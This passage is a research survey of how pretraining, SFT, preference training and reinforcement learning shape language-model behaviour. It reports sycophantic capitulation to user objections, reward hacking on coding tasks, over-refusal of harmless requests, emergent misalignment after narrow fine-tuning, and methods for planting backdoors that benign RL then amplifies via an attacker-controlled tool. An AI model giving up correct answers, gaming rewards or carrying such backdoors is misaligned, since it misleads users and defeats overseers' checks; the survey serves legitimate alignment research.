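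The tendency to give up correct answers when a user objects mostly appeared in post-training. When the user gave no reason and no alternative answer, the base models largely kept their correct answers. Every post-trained checkpoint gave them up more often than its base model did at the same level of certainty. This increase was already present after SFT. In Tülu 3, the SFT checkpoint was the most likely to give in, and DPO made it less so. In OLMo-2, the rate rose at every stage.

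### How much the preference stage adds

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests at each training stage of three open models. The factual test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question under increasingly forceful objections. The opinion test measured how often it sided with the user's stated views, with 50% as the neutral score. The social test covered excessive emotional validation, evasive advice and acceptance of the user's assumptions. The table shows the scores as percentages.

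| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference stage | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Factual** | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| **Factual** | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| **Factual** | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| **Opinion** | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| **Opinion** | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| **Opinion** | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
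| **Social** | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| **Social** | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| **Social** | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

The preference stage raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Across all nine, the score rose by only about 0.3 points on average. Scores changed much more between the base model and the SFT checkpoint, with social scores rising by 27 to 35 points and factual scores falling by 8 to 18. For SmolLM3, these changes also include the effect of mid-training, a late part of pretraining. Its factual score was only 24.5% after mid-training, and SFT then raised it to 53.4%. The largest increase after SFT, 11.7 points on Olmo 3's opinion test, came during the final reinforcement learning stage.

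These figures are strong evidence against the idea that sycophancy begins only with preference training. They are weaker evidence that preference data doesn't contribute to it, because, as Yang and colleagues point out, much of the SFT data was written by other models that had themselves been trained on preferences. The preference stages in these three models also used DPO or a close variant, so the results may not apply to reinforcement learning on users' ratings, as in GPT-4o, or to PPO. Shapira and colleagues found more sycophancy after PPO than after SFT.

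### When neutral-looking pairs make a model give in

The main counter-evidence comes from one of the same models. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 factual questions that Olmo 3 7B answered correctly, then challenged its answers in 11 ways. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. The rate stayed about the same during the later reinforcement learning.

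Yang and colleagues' factual test showed a rise of only 3.3 points at the same stage. Their test's much higher starting rate doesn't explain the difference, because in log-odds the increase from 12% to 32% is about 1.2, while that from 60.5% to 63.8% is about 0.14. The type of challenge probably matters more. Blank and colleagues used short objections and required short answers, whereas Yang and colleagues used a series of rebuttals that added justifications and citations. DPO may have made Olmo 3 more likely to give in to bare disagreement without making it much more responsive to an apparent argument.

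Blank and colleagues also changed the preference data directly. Training on only the pairs written by a large and a small Qwen model produced a rate of 35%. When they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs, the rate fell to 0.6%, far below the SFT level. The prompts, answers and starting model were the same, so the labels alone caused the drop. This is the best evidence that late preference data can determine how readily a model gives in.

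Little in the preference data predicted the increase in sycophancy. Of roughly 260,000 pairs, only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, the labels favoured that answer only 10.6% of the time. According to Shapira and colleagues' theory, training on such pairs should reduce sycophancy on the prompts in those pairs. The increase must therefore have generalised from other pairs, apparently from the difference between the two Qwen models, since the larger one gave in far more often.

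Blank and colleagues filtered out up to 60,000 suspicious pairs with little effect, and *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports only a slight reduction after removing 30,000. The signal seems to be spread thinly across the whole dataset. Further SFT on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, so the contrast between preferred and rejected answers mattered as well as their content.

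In Tülu 3, the choice of preference data determined whether DPO made the model more or less likely to give in. Blank and colleagues found that capitulation fell slightly at the DPO stage in the official version, whose pairs came from a wider range of models. Yao and colleagues and Yang and colleagues also found a fall there. When Blank and colleagues retrained the model on pairs from the two Qwen models, the rate more than doubled from its SFT level.

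### How often a model yields and on which questions

An average score can hide another effect of late training. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 open model lineages on short moral stories. In one, a person puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They supplied the assistant's first verdict, had the user disagree, and measured how much more often the model abandoned the verdict after this disagreement than after a neutral reply.

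In most lineages, the model already yielded before post-training. In Olmo 3 7B, the extra chance of abandoning the verdict rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps of mid-training, which introduced instruction-style data. Across 29 lineages, this figure typically changed by 11 points between the base and final models, in either direction. These results seem to conflict with Yao and colleagues' finding that base models rarely capitulate, but that study tested whether a model would keep its own correct answer. A base model may be less likely to keep a verdict that someone else wrote for it.

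Post-training had a much clearer effect on *which* stories made a model yield. Huang and Cai measured how well each checkpoint predicted this pattern in the final model, beyond what could be predicted from its behaviour without pressure. A score of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no additional information. The SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B Instruct scored 0.53 and its DPO checkpoint scored 0.92, so much of the final pattern formed during DPO. For the Think version, the scores were 0.89 and 0.91, so nearly all of the pattern was set by the end of SFT.

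## What later fine-tuning erases and what survives it

How recently a model learned something is a poor guide to whether it will survive later training. Later fine-tuning can undo refusals with very little data, and narrow training on bad answers can damage behaviour far outside its subject. But many earlier effects survive. Patterns from pretraining persist through reinforcement learning, and a behaviour planted during SFT can even grow stronger in a later stage that was not designed to encourage it.

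### Removing refusals

Researchers found that fine-tuning a chat model on a small set of harmful examples could make it much more willing to answer harmful requests. Even fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakened refusals. This is good evidence that later training can override safety training, whichever earlier stage taught the model to refuse.

Training away refusals also tends to change other behaviour. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* examines helpful-only models, which comply even with harmful requests. Many existing ones are sycophantic, lack a coherent character and are hard to steer with instructions. A helpful-only model may comply with a harmful request even when its system prompt tells it to be harmless, which suggests that the training broke its ability to refuse and did not simply make it more obedient. Fine-tuning other models to stop refusing reproduced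 many of these faults.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to prompts unrelated to programming. This spread from a narrow fault to general bad behaviour is known as emergent misalignment. It did not occur when the training requests gave an innocent reason for wanting insecure code. Since the code was insecure in both cases, the model had apparently learned something from the intentions the answers implied.

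Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with several other datasets and in models without safety training. OpenAI, where they worked, reported that training on wrong answers in any one of many narrow subjects caused the effect, but training on correct answers did not.

The effect does not require a large model either. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each dataset paired questions on one topic, such as medicine or extreme sports, with subtly incorrect answers written by GPT-4o. After each training run, they collected 400 answers to eight open-ended questions and had another model rate them. Every model they tested became misaligned while still writing coherently. One answer recommended that doctors perform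 unnecessary surgery to earn more money.

Reinforcement learning can have the same result. OpenAI trained its reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded incorrect information or vulnerable code, and the model became broadly misaligned. The effect was strongest in a helpful-only version that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Earlier refusal training therefore seems to have partly protected the ordinary version from the later harmful training.

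A developer can also cause emergent misalignment by accident. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to reproduce an Anthropic experiment in which models found ways to cheat on ordinary coding tasks during reinforcement learning. A flawed reward reinforced the cheating, and the models then misbehaved on unrelated tests.

In a later OpenAI experiment, described in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. Although the training data contained only medical advice, the model's score fell about as much on a general misalignment test (by 0.36) as on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations (by 0.35). Both scores have a maximum of 1.

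### Whether the earlier behaviour is gone

Overriding a behaviour doesn't necessarily erase it. Soligo and colleagues provide some evidence that the earlier behaviour was still there, even though these results look like strong support for the idea that the most recent training determines how a model behaves.

Researchers compared a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) on misaligned and aligned answers, and took the average difference as a single direction. Adding this direction to an ordinary model's activations while it was running produced misaligned answers, and removing it from a misaligned model's activations largely restored good behaviour. The same direction also worked on models fine-tuned on different datasets. Fine-tuning probably activated a competing tendency rather than destroying what the model had learned about good behaviour, because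 such a small intervention should not have been able to bring back something that was destroyed.

Soligo and colleagues also tried to confine the bad behaviour to one domain. Mixing in good advice on other topics did not work, but a KL penalty for changing answers in other domains did. A model can therefore learn to give bad advice only about medicine, but ordinary fine-tuning does not produce this result. The general solution, in which the model behaves badly across domains, fitted the training data with a smaller change to the weights than the narrow one, and small disturbances to it harmed the fit less. It also had a larger effect on the model's predictions of pretraining text.

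This last result suggests that the model had already learned a general notion of a malicious character in pretraining, and that the late data then selected it. That would explain why a dataset about medicine could change a model's views on artificial intelligence or the role of women. Soligo and colleagues are cautious about this interpretation because they ran no pretraining experiments and have not shown that their measures can predict how a new model will generalise.

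### Elasticity and the pull of pretraining

Another explanation for fragile alignment is that models tend to return to their pretraining behaviour. Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity and derive it from data compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because it can encode likelier tokens in fewer bits. A token with a predicted probability of one in eight takes three bits, while a token with a probability of one in two takes one bit. Training a model is therefore much like teaching it to compress its training data.

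In this theory, further training changes how well the model compresses each earlier dataset, and the smaller the dataset, the larger the change. If the pretraining data were 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, further training would affect compression of the alignment data roughly 1,000 times as much as compression of the pretraining data, so the model would lose its alignment long before it lost its ability to write. In experiments, Ji and colleagues found that elasticity increased with the size of the model and the amount of pretraining data.

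*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises two consequences of the theory: a pretrained model is hard to align in the first place (resistance), and a more deeply aligned model reverts faster when later training disturbs it (rebound). In Ji and colleagues' experiments, models trained on more examples of good behaviour did better at first but deteriorated faster when fine-tuned on bad examples.

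Elasticity would make late preference data weak because there is so little of it, and coming near the end of training would not protect it. But Ji and colleagues consider the theory's main limitation to be its assumption about how the data are distributed. They also could not afford to test elasticity systematically throughout all of pretraining and alignment.

The rebound result also has a simpler possible explanation. If one model behaves well 90% of the time and another 70%, and the same harmful fine-tuning brings both down to 20%, the first loses 70 points and the second 50. The first declines faster even if neither model tends to return to its pretrained behaviour. A faster decline is therefore weak evidence of elasticity unless the better model also ends up worse or comes to resemble its base model more closely.

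### Planted behaviours that outlast later training

Researchers can test more directly whether a behaviour survives fine-tuning by planting it and then trying to remove it. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues reported that planted bad behaviour could persist through safety training. Their models behaved normally unless the prompt contained a particular trigger, so the bad behaviour rarely appeared during the training meant to remove it.

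Many planted behaviours have since turned out to be fragile. For instance, fine-tuning a model to talk like a pirate removed several that earlier researchers had created, even though the pirate training was unrelated to them. In follow-up experiments on what makes such behaviours last, the researchers planted 15 in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, including mentioning cats and insulting the user. Each behaviour appeared only after a trigger, and the later pirate training contained no triggers.

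Planted behaviours survived much better when the researchers trained all the model's weights than when they used LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the originals fixed. When all the weights had been trained, pirate training made the behaviours only about 25% less common, on average, before it cut the model's mathematics score by 10%. A trigger that asked for the behaviour in plain words also worked better than an arbitrary string of characters. Training for longer did not reliably help, and larger models were not consistently more robust.

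The planted behaviours were the last thing each model had learned, so the researchers tested whether recency explained the losses. They trained the model on the answers to a general knowledge test and then gave it the pirate training, and it forgot very little. Recent learning is therefore not always fragile, although memorised answers may be easier to retain than a more complex behaviour.

### When later training strengthens what came before

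Later training can also amplify an earlier behaviour. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, used poisoned SFT data to teach Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to consult an attacker-controlled outside tool. After SFT, the attack succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. Zhang then ran ordinary reinforcement learning without altering its data, rewards or procedure. The success rate rose to 40–98% on prompts like those used in the reinforcement learning and to 13–30% on held-out prompts.

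The planted behaviour, consulting the tool, became more common because it brought more reward than the model's own attempts. The attacker can make the tool always return the right answer, so with a pass/fail reward, the average advantage of consulting it equals the model's own failure rate. For example, suppose a model starts out consulting the tool 0.2% of the time. Under the ideal RLHF solution with beta at 0.1, that rises to about 45% if the model fails 60% of the tasks by itself, and to about 98% if it fails all of them.

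A rate of 0.2%, or one answer in 500, is common enough for reinforcement learning to find quickly, unlike the rate of one in 88,000 in the earlier flattery example. A rare behaviour can therefore survive if the later stage still samples it and happens to reward it.

Zhang also found that the tool's answers during reinforcement learning could give the models biases, such as a preference for certain brands. These biases remained even when the models made no tool calls. AI auditors struggled to find the problem, and only 4.5% of the cases they flagged were real.

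The same reinforcement learning would not have made the attack succeed on a clean model, although someone comparing checkpoints would attribute nearly all of the attack's success to reinforcement learning.

### What reinforcement learning selects from pretraining

Most studies of reinforcement learning start from a released base model whose pretraining data are secret, which makes it hard to tell what the later stage added. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining models from scratch, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. Alongside general mathematical text, they used sets of solved problems with recognisable formats:

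- TinyGSM, whose solutions are short computer programs.
- OpenMathInstruct1, whose solutions are programs in a different style.
- OpenMathInstruct2, whose solutions are in ordinary language.

They then trained the models on school mathematics problems with PPO. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right, so the models got no direct reward for using the format.

After pretraining on all three sets, the smaller model answered in a mix of formats. Within one pass through the reinforcement learning problems, almost all its answers were in the TinyGSM format, and most of the accuracy gain came during this switch. The model kept improving within that format, partly by following its conventions more consistently. Towards the end, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts was correct fell slightly because the attempts had become less varied.

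The late stage thus drastically changed the form of the answers, but the new form was one the model had already learned in pretraining. A stronger KL penalty preserved some of the ordinary-language answers with little effect on accuracy. The ideal RLHF solution predicts this trade-off, though the reward here was verifiable and involved no preference data.

During reinforcement learning, models usually settled on the format that had been most accurate after pretraining, but the outcome was not always predictable. In one mixture, the model initially used the OpenMathInstruct1 format for 62% of its answers and TinyGSM for 28%, then switched to TinyGSM, which was more accurate. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the initial proportions were similar and TinyGSM was still more accurate, but the model settled on OpenMathInstruct1 and its overall accuracy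 fell.

Model size also affected the final format. After pretraining on all three sets, the larger model ended up using ordinary language, even though this was initially its least common format and TinyGSM was more accurate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model had more capacity to solve problems in ordinary language, while the smaller one had to rely on simple programs.

Pretraining also explained more of the final ability than reinforcement learning did. Zhao and colleagues pretrained the larger model on five mixtures and tested each version on MATH-500, a harder set of problems. Reinforcement learning added 4.0 to 10.4 percentage points, but the final scores ranged from 9.6% to 44.4%. The version with the lowest final score was trained on only TinyGSM's solved problems, and all the versions above 40% were trained on OpenMathInstruct2, which contains problems similar to those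 in the test.

With GRPO, the model also converged on one format, though less smoothly. Repeated fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers caused only a mild shift, probably because each round restarted from the base model. This fits Wolf and colleagues' experiments on repeated RLHF, where restarting from an earlier checkpoint stopped changes from building up.

The models were tiny and went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning on a single subject. A chatbot's SFT stage would normally narrow the choice of formats before any late stage began. The experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning can depend heavily on the formats a model learned in pretraining, but it cannot show how much of a commercial model's style comes from pretraining.

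### Pretraining text about AI

Pretraining may also influence the assistant's character. Tice and colleagues (2026) study alignment pretraining, which adds descriptions of AI behaviour to a model's early training data. If these descriptions affect the finished model, that would be evidence that late training does not determine everything about the assistant's character.

OpenAI repeated the experiment with larger models, adding the documents during mid-training and then using about as much RLVR as it did for its reasoning model o4-mini. Afterwards, these models still behaved differently from models trained without the documents on multiple-choice tests and in various chat settings, and they were just as capable. The results were much less consistent when the models acted as agents. Some tests of scheming that closely resembled the documents showed an improvement, but the models did not improve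 broadly.

Surprisingly, in most settings, documents about badly behaved AI systems led to the same improvements as documents about well-behaved ones. OpenAI had not added any preference training that could have taught the models which example to follow. The documents may have made ideas such as honesty and deception more familiar to the models without giving them a particular character, in which case the subject of the early data survived but not the attitude it expressed.

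In these results, an early description of behaviour had the clearest lasting effect in situations close to the one described, even after a long stage of reinforcement learning. It seems harder for a model to go from reading about an AI system's choices to making similar choices with tools.

### Training good behaviour to last

The experiment by Jagadeesh and colleagues is the most direct attempt to make good behaviour survive harmful fine-tuning. They replaced 5% of the data in an ordinary reinforcement learning run with conversations intended to reward beneficial traits, such as honesty, openness to correction and care about serious risks. A language model wrote the conversations, each with its own criteria for a good answer. In one, a warehouse director wants brighter status lights on 620 robots within 50 minutes, and a good answer avoids updating the whole fleet for a cosmetic change.

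A second model started from the same checkpoint and trained on ordinary data alone, with the same amount of computing power. The model whose training included the trait data did better on 44 of 53 tests that differed from its training. The average improvement was 9.1 percentage points, and 30 gains and 3 losses were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. When the researchers limited the trait data to health, the model still improved on most tests unrelated to health, including tests of whether it cheats on coding tasks.

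Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved significantly on seven. A small amount of late data can therefore have broad effects, but those effects depend on what is rewarded, not only on the prompts.

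The researchers tested whether the good behaviour would last by fine-tuning two models on bad medical advice. One had gone through reinforcement learning with the trait data, and the other had gone through none. The table shows how far each model's score fell.

| Test | Without reinforcement learning | With beneficial-trait training |
|---|---|---|
| **HealthBench** | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| **HealthBench Professional** | 0.30 | 0.21 |
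| **General misalignment** | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| **Alignment questions** | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| **Following OpenAI's Model Spec** | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The earlier training gave little protection on health, the subject of the harmful data, where it reduced the average loss across the two tests by only about a fifth. Across the three broader tests, it reduced the loss by about 70%. Whether the later data covered a behaviour directly was therefore a much better predictor of damage than which training came last.

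The other model had no reinforcement learning at all, so any long stage of reinforcement learning might have provided the same protection, an important weakness that Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison lacks a control model with the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning and no trait data. OpenAI describes the evidence as preliminary, and it comes from only one kind of harmful fine-tuning.

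A separate test with harmful prompts did include this control. Instructions to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the ordinary model's average score by 0.251, from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait-trained model's by 0.119, from 0.455 to about 0.336. Instructions to give careful medical advice affected both models about equally, so the trait training had not simply made the model ignore its instructions. This makes it more likely that the trait data also contributed to the resistance to fine-tuning, although resisting a prompt is different from resisting a change to the weights.

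These results seem to conflict with the rebound Ji and colleagues describe. In their experiments, more training on good behaviour led to faster deterioration, whereas OpenAI's model deteriorated less. The difference may come from OpenAI's use of reinforcement learning on varied conversations, or from the missing control. Either way, it would be wrong to treat faster rebound as a general law.

Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, attempted a replication with open models and their own synthetic data. They trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps, with 16 answers to each of 32 prompts per step (51,200 answers in total). The model improved on traits in new subjects and on other alignment tests, and it became more resistant to harmful personas in prompts. Results on other models were much weaker. They suspect that their data were not good enough and that newer models had less room for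 improvement. The broad benefit has therefore appeared in more than one model, but not reliably. The replicated results they summarise do not include resistance to harmful fine-tuning.

In one set of character-training experiments, protection against corrupting fine-tuning seemed to depend less on which trait the developers chose than on how they taught it. They explored each trait in many different situations and then had the model reflect on its own character. The researchers hypothesize, but have not shown, that this method protects the model by giving it a more stable identity.

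A developer can also preserve a good trait by passing it on to the next model. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, see this as a benefit of the inheritance they found in the Gemini experiments described earlier. If reinforcement learning gives a teacher model a desirable behaviour, SFT on the teacher's answers should make that behaviour easier to transfer to later models.

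Training a model on the reasons for good behaviour may help that behaviour carry over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas. Training directly on similar cases improved the models' scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the test placed the model itself in the dilemma. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about well-behaved AI systems, also helped.

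Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This makes it harder to test whether the effects of alignment training survive later fine-tuning. If a model behaves well after alignment training but badly in a new setting several stages later, the later training may have erased the good behaviour, or the behaviour may never have extended to that setting. To tell which happened, researchers need to test the model in that setting both before and after the later training.

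## What preference training changes in the data and inside the model

Testing a model before and after a training stage can only reveal changes in behaviour that someone thought to test for, so researchers also examine the preference data and the model's internals. Audits of preference data have found that the labels tend to favour structured, detailed and confident answers, and can discourage refusals. Such audits can predict many of the changes DPO makes. Measurements inside the model are harder to interpret, because the size of an internal change is a poor predictor of its effect on behaviour.

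### What separates preferred answers from rejected ones

The simplest audit starts from a list of traits. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) had a language model pick the answer in each pair that showed more of a trait, then compared its choices with people's votes. A trait's score is roughly the share of pairs in which the preferred answer showed more of it, minus the share in which the rejected answer did. On votes from LMArena, structured formatting scored 0.17, so the more structured answer won about 17 more pairs in every 100 than it lost. Verbosity scored 0.16, factual correctness 0.11 and confidence 0.10. Conciseness scored −0.09, while refusing and admitting uncertainty each scored −0.05.

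A fixed list misses traits that nobody expected. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, avoided this with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks a long list of numbers into a few recognisable features. They applied it to the difference between the two answers in each pair and had a language model describe each feature. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length. The table shows some of the results for five datasets, excluding questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics.

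| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| **LMArena** | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| **LMArena** | Refuses the request | −31 |
| **HH-RLHF (Anthropic, 2022)** | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| **HH-RLHF (Anthropic, 2022)** | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| **PRISM** | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
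| **Community Alignment** | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| **Reddit** | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

The style preferences fit the weak version of the claim, but the labels also carry information about safety, which can conflict between datasets. LMArena's voters penalised refusals, often choosing unsafe answers instead, while Anthropic's crowdworkers preferred the model to deflect unethical requests. A developer who mixes the two datasets may weaken both signals.

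These figures are correlations, and a model can learn a correlation that the annotators never intended. The Community Alignment annotators were mostly centrist or left-leaning and probably did not object to sustainability, but it was irrelevant to many of their prompts. A reward model might still learn to penalize it in responses to prompts where it is relevant.

Movva and colleagues tested whether a small group of labels could matter by reversing up to 1,000 LMArena labels that most strongly favoured unsafe answers over refusals. A reward model trained on the original labels chose the safe answer in 8.9% of test cases, where guessing would give 25%. Reversing 1,000 labels raised this to 46.2% without significantly affecting the model's other scores. They did not train a chat model with this reward model, so the effect on a finished assistant could be larger or smaller.

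Annotators also cannot directly favour a trait if the two answers they compare never differ in it. PRISM's answers came from 21 different models and varied mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's answers came from one model, which the researchers had prompted for answers with diverse values, and varied more in content. The choice of models and prompts therefore limits which preferences annotators can express.

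### How an audit predicts a behaviour

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used an audit to predict what DPO would change, then ran the training to check. Their main dataset was Dolci, the roughly 260,000 preference pairs behind Olmo 3. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on Olmo's SFT data and applied a sparse autoencoder to its activations, so the features were concepts that the model already represented. One of their findings concerned physics questions, and they reached it in four steps:

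1. They ran the prompts and both answers through the model and recorded which features were active.
2. They grouped features that tended to occur together. One group picked out prompts containing speculative physics, and another picked out a difference between answers that involved praising the user.
3. For the physics prompts, they measured how much stronger the praise features were in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. They then subtracted the same figure for all other prompts.
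4. The result was large and positive, so they predicted that DPO would increase praise on this kind of prompt.

Suppose praise appears in 50% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones on physics prompts, but in 10% and 9% on other prompts. The gaps are 30 points and 1 point, so the score is their difference, 29 points. Subtracting the second gap matters because preferred answers may contain more of almost everything if they are longer.

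As predicted, the model praised users who asked pseudo-profound or nonsensical physics questions after DPO, whereas the SFT model had replied neutrally. Scores on general sycophancy tests barely changed, and the SFT model's scores were already high. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the company's own account of the research, describes other oddities that few developers would think to test for. In one group of pairs, the preferred answers were stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, and the rejected answers were polite refusals. The DPO-trained model wrote such stories enthusiastically.

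For features common throughout the dataset, the predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much each feature changed during DPO. For features tied to a particular kind of prompt, they explained 58%, perhaps because many of these prompt groups made up only about 0.1% of the data. Bhalla and colleagues measured the changes on prompts from Dolci itself, so the predictions may be less accurate for unfamiliar prompts.

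The 90% figure means that the content of the preference data largely explains what DPO changed, not that it explains 90% of the finished model's behaviour. If DPO changed very little, an audit could predict every change and the late data would still be unimportant.

Bhalla and colleagues found little clearly sycophantic data in Dolci apart from the physics questions. An audit like theirs could therefore miss the rise in capitulation that Blank and colleagues measured after DPO on the same pairs.

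### Weaker refusals and habits from earlier stages

The most serious problem Bhalla and colleagues found was that many pairs favoured answers that complied with harmful requests. In one example from Goodfire, the prompt describes a fictional world without ethics, where the model plays a rogue AI that must find someone selling a particular substance. The preferred answer played along and the rejected one refused.

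DPO made all four tested models, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters, more willing to comply with harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones. This fits the shift in values that Sun and colleagues found in Olmo 3. It may also explain why some overall safety scores hardly moved, since a score that counts both kinds of mistake can stay level when one becomes more common and the other less common.

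Bhalla and colleagues then tried to keep the benefits of DPO without the loss of safety. The most reliable method was to adjust the reward during training according to how strongly each answer expressed refusal. This increased refusals of harmful requests while keeping much of DPO's improvement in general ability. Late preference data had therefore caused a loss of safety that the other gains did not require.

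They had less success with the strange fan fiction. They filtered out the matching preference pairs, but DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data, and suggest that other preference pairs, perhaps ones that encouraged ordinary fan fiction, strengthened a behaviour the model had learned during SFT.

An experiment with a planted behaviour supports the same conclusion. Bhalla and colleagues rewrote 5% of the data so that the answers mentioned goblins, and the model then mentioned goblins in about half its answers to unrelated test questions. They changed the SFT data as well as the preference pairs because they thought DPO was very unlikely to teach a trait that the SFT model almost never showed.

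### Where in an answer the signal lies

Annotators judge whole answers, but the beginning often contains enough information to identify the better one. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, give the example of asking whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger, where the first sentence of each answer is enough to show which answer is better. To see how common this is, they cut the ends off both answers in every pair and trained reward models on what remained. The table shows how often these reward models chose the better answer on a standard test, by how much of each training answer was kept.

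| Training data | Whole answer | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Skywork** | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| **UltraFeedback** | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| **RLHFlow** | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| **SHP (written by people)** | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

The first half of each answer was about as useful as the whole answer, and for RLHFlow it was better. DPO gave a similar result. Training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on whole answers raised its length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate from 21.5% to 24.9%, and training on the first half raised it to 25.2%. Training on the first quarter gave no improvement.

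These averages include some losses. With Skywork's answers cut to 40% of their length, accuracy rose from 70% to 81% on reasoning but fell from 81% to 70% on ordinary chat. The cuts were proportional, so longer answers stayed longer and the reward model could still use length as a clue. In these results, the second half of an answer was often redundant for predicting the label, but the people who judged the answers may still have cared about it.

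Qi and colleagues also compared a DPO-trained model with its SFT version, token by token. The two differed most at the start of an answer and became more alike as it continued. Having the DPO model write only the opening and the SFT model write the rest gave a better balance between reward and KL divergence than blending the two models at every token. DPO therefore worked largely by changing the opening, after which the SFT model could continue in the same direction. Qi and colleagues warn that such shallow training may improve test scores without bringing the model closer to human values.

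### How many weights change

The most literal way to measure change inside a model is to count how many of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, differ afterwards. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public checkpoints and counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. After reinforcement learning or preference optimisation, 68.5–96.0% of the weights were unchanged. For Tülu 3's DPO stage, the figure was 81.4% in the 8-billion-parameter model and 95.2% in the 70-billion-parameter one. SFT left only 6–15% unchanged.

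The changed weights were scattered fairly evenly through almost the whole network. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a DPO run but allowed only these weights to change, they got a nearly identical model with slightly better scores.

The number of weights that appear to change in preference training depends heavily on how computers store numbers, so a low count doesn't show that training barely affected the model. Models usually run in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of stored weights were unchanged after a single step of reinforcement learning, even though about 99% had received a training signal. A weight has to move by roughly 1/256 of its size before its stored value changes. For a weight of 0.0256, that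 is 0.0001, which would take more than 30 steps in the same direction at a typical step size of 0.000003.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the comparison with a threshold that accounted for each weight's size. They found that 36–92% of weights were unchanged after RLVR, compared with 0.6–18.8% after SFT. Raising the learning rate removed most of this apparent lack of change, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained in full precision. Zhu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning does tend to leave some weights alone, but that rounding hides small changes to them, so the percentage of unchanged weights overstates the pattern.

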